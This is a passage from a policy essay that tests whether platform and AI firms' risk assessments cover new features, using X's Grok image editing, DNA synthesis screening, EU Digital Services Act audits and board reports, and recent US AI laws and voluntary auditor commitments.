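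| Acts early enough | Fail: removal follows publication | Pass: screening comes before shipping | Pass |
| Can handle the volume | Not known | Not known | Partly: one tool flagged too many harmless sequences |
| Someone can stop it | Not known | Partly: suppliers can refuse orders, but can't stop the release of design software | Partly: same limit |
| Signs that would reopen the judgment | Fail: none published | Not known | Partly: researchers named a danger sign, but no threshold |

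DNA screening had much the same fault as X's hash matching, but improving the screening software was enough to make the control useful again, because a DNA company screens an order before making anything. Improving X's hash matching would not have stopped Grok from posting a new image.

The repaired screening still doesn't pass every test. Its best result relies on computer predictions of which toxins would work. The researchers' warning about toxins that hardly resemble known ones is useful, but a DNA company would need to turn it into a number, such as a minimum detection rate for toxins designed with each new tool.

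X's column is harsh partly because X was writing an annual report, not defending Grok's image editing, which it opened to everyone four months later. The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the feature separately before launch. If it did, the public should eventually be able to read that assessment. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators that works with the Commission, says platforms must publish these assessments as well as their annual reports.

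### What auditors can see under the DSA

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year, and gives the auditor access to their data and premises. Auditors can see far more than the public. The second round of audits covered 23 services, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

X's audit shows that this access may reveal little about a coverage claim. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), by the accounting firm BDO, covers 75 requirements. BDO reached positive conclusions on 51, some with comments. For another 14, no relevant event had occurred, so BDO checked only how X had designed its processes. It did not test the remaining ten, which included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

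BDO left those ten out because the Commission was already investigating them. BDO said it lacked documents explaining the basis for the investigations and so couldn't design suitable tests. Its overall opinion was "negative" for this reason, and would otherwise have been "positive with comments". The rating is therefore almost no evidence of whether X's controls worked. If other auditors follow BDO's approach, the public will learn less from an audit about a firm's risk assessment when a regulator doubts it.

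The audit period also ended on June 30, 2025, months before X opened Grok's image editing to everyone, so the audit can't show whether X's process covered the risks of that release. BDO warned that risk assessments depend on known risks and expert judgment, and may not account for "new or unprecedented events".

Audits are also hard to compare. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that each platform and auditor largely took its own approach, and that both the assessments and the audits contained few specific metrics. A reader would need such metrics to judge whether a control works.

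### What the European Board and the public can see

The European Board for Digital Services publishes a yearly report on the most prominent systemic risks. For its second report, in July 2026, the Board used the published risk assessments of 25 services, audits, platforms' records of moderation decisions, and evidence from researchers, campaign groups and national authorities. It included risks that the platforms had missed if several independent experts had confirmed them. It also named generative AI features built into platforms as a risk factor and said that sexual deepfakes had spread widely on some services.

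The Board can show that a risk appears across many platforms, which a single firm's auditor cannot. But it did not judge whether any firm had complied with the law. It listed hash matching among the measures against CSAM but warned readers not to take any listed measure as "best" or even "good" practice. A firm therefore can't cite the Board's report as evidence that its own process is adequate.

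The DSA asks the Board to identify best practices, and the Board says it will do so as experience builds up. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, criticized the first report for listing measures without considering whether they worked. Watolla also found that Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google used no scale. A "low" risk at one firm may therefore not mean the same thing at another.

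One of Watolla's criticisms seems mistaken. She wrote that the Board had limited itself to harms that had already happened, but the sentence she quoted says that it did not present an overview of such harms. Her point about effectiveness still stands and also applies to the second report. Scott (2025) added in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that regulators still depended on companies to flag potential problems. The Board expects this to improve as researchers use their right under the DSA to request data from platforms.

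The public sees the least. In its published report, X blacked out the number of accounts it had suspended and posts it had removed for child sexual exploitation. It had used those figures to estimate how likely the harm was, so readers can't check the estimate. The Commission receives the full reports but has been reluctant to release them. It refused a journalist's request for X's 2023 assessment on the general presumption that disclosure could harm X's commercial interests, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission should analyse risk assessment report of social media firm X* (2025). The Ombudsman called this maladministration and recommended that the Commission examine the document individually and release as much as possible.

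### What US laws and the new auditors may add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarize their risk assessments when releasing new frontier models. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state could directly challenge some claims that existing processes cover new risks. But the law reserves "catastrophic" for risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Sexual images of individual women and a chatbot's conversation with one suicidal teenager fall far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on severe harm from the most powerful models.

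Another California law from 2025, SB 243, is closer to the chatbot cases. As enacted, it will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will show that a control exists and how often it is used, but not whether it works. Counting ChatGPT's referrals in Adam Raine's case has the same weakness.

Outside auditors in the United States could soon see much more. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before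 those standards are set.

These auditors' contracts will largely determine what they can see. To judge a coverage claim, they would need the results of failed tests as well as successful ones, records of launch decisions, and permission to run their own tests on products before release. They would also need to publish enough for others to know what they checked. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a safety team and a written policy could approve a process that has never been applied to the new risk.

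### Objections to the tests

Anyone who knows what Grok did can easily see which control was missing, but X's staff had to consider 13 broad risks and many features beforehand. The tests also draw on X's case, so X's poor results are unsurprising, and the table can't prove that the tests would predict the next failure. A fairer trial would apply the tests to a group of products before launch, record the answers, and compare those answers with what happened.

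But hindsight is only part of the explanation. X's own report had already mentioned AI-made CSAM and the gap in its enforcement against non-consensual nudity. The DNA researchers found their gap without a disaster to learn from, by asking how a new tool could affect an existing control.

Testing also delays useful products, including ones that make people safer. If Meta had spent another 30 days testing its newer AI system, which stops about 5,000 scam attempts a day, about 150,000 attempts might have got through. The harm from delay is a good reason to run a new system alongside the old one or release it to a small group first, but a weaker reason to skip tests that take an afternoon, such as asking an image generator to undress someone in a photograph.

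A small firm like Nomi, the companion app with seven employees, could hardly run a surge exercise or hire an auditor. The DSA exempts smaller services from its systemic-risk duties, which apply only to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That is sensible for harms that depend on reach, but a chatbot can harm a suicidal user however few customers it has. Small firms could share test sets and hash lists, or rely on evidence from the company that supplies their model if it covers the same use. A firm that can't afford to show that a dangerous feature is safe can also leave it out, as Character.AI did when it stopped under-18s in Australia from chatting with its characters.

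Publishing the details of safeguards can help people evade them. An offender who sees a list of blocked search terms knows which words to avoid, and the DNA researchers had good reason to restrict their most sensitive data. But a firm can publish how many attacks it tried, what kind they were and how many succeeded without publishing the prompts. It can give the rest to an auditor or regulator in confidence. X has less reason to keep its count of suspended accounts secret, since the number would be of very little use to an offender.

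### When less proof is enough

Eight tests would be excessive for a tool that suggests captions for holiday photos, because the user can delete a silly caption. When harms are minor and easy to undo, a firm could reasonably launch after naming the product and the risk, making sure someone can switch the product off, and saying what would make them do so. It could learn the rest from a small release.

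X, for example, rated copyright infringement as a low-severity harm that it could probably remedy by removing the copy and restoring the owner's rights, but it considered the harm from child sexual abuse material impossible to remedy. A firm whose image generator sometimes imitates a cartoon character could therefore start with less proof on copyright, but the generator would need to pass all eight tests on child sexual abuse material before anyone outside the firm used it.

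The lighter route gives firms a reason to call their risks minor. As with changes to a railway, a firm should have to record why it thinks a harm is minor and reversible, and add up small harms when a product has millions of users. The EU has decided that no evidence from the firm would be enough for some products, such as AI nudification tools. Its ban on these tools began to apply in early December 2026, as Vergnolle notes.
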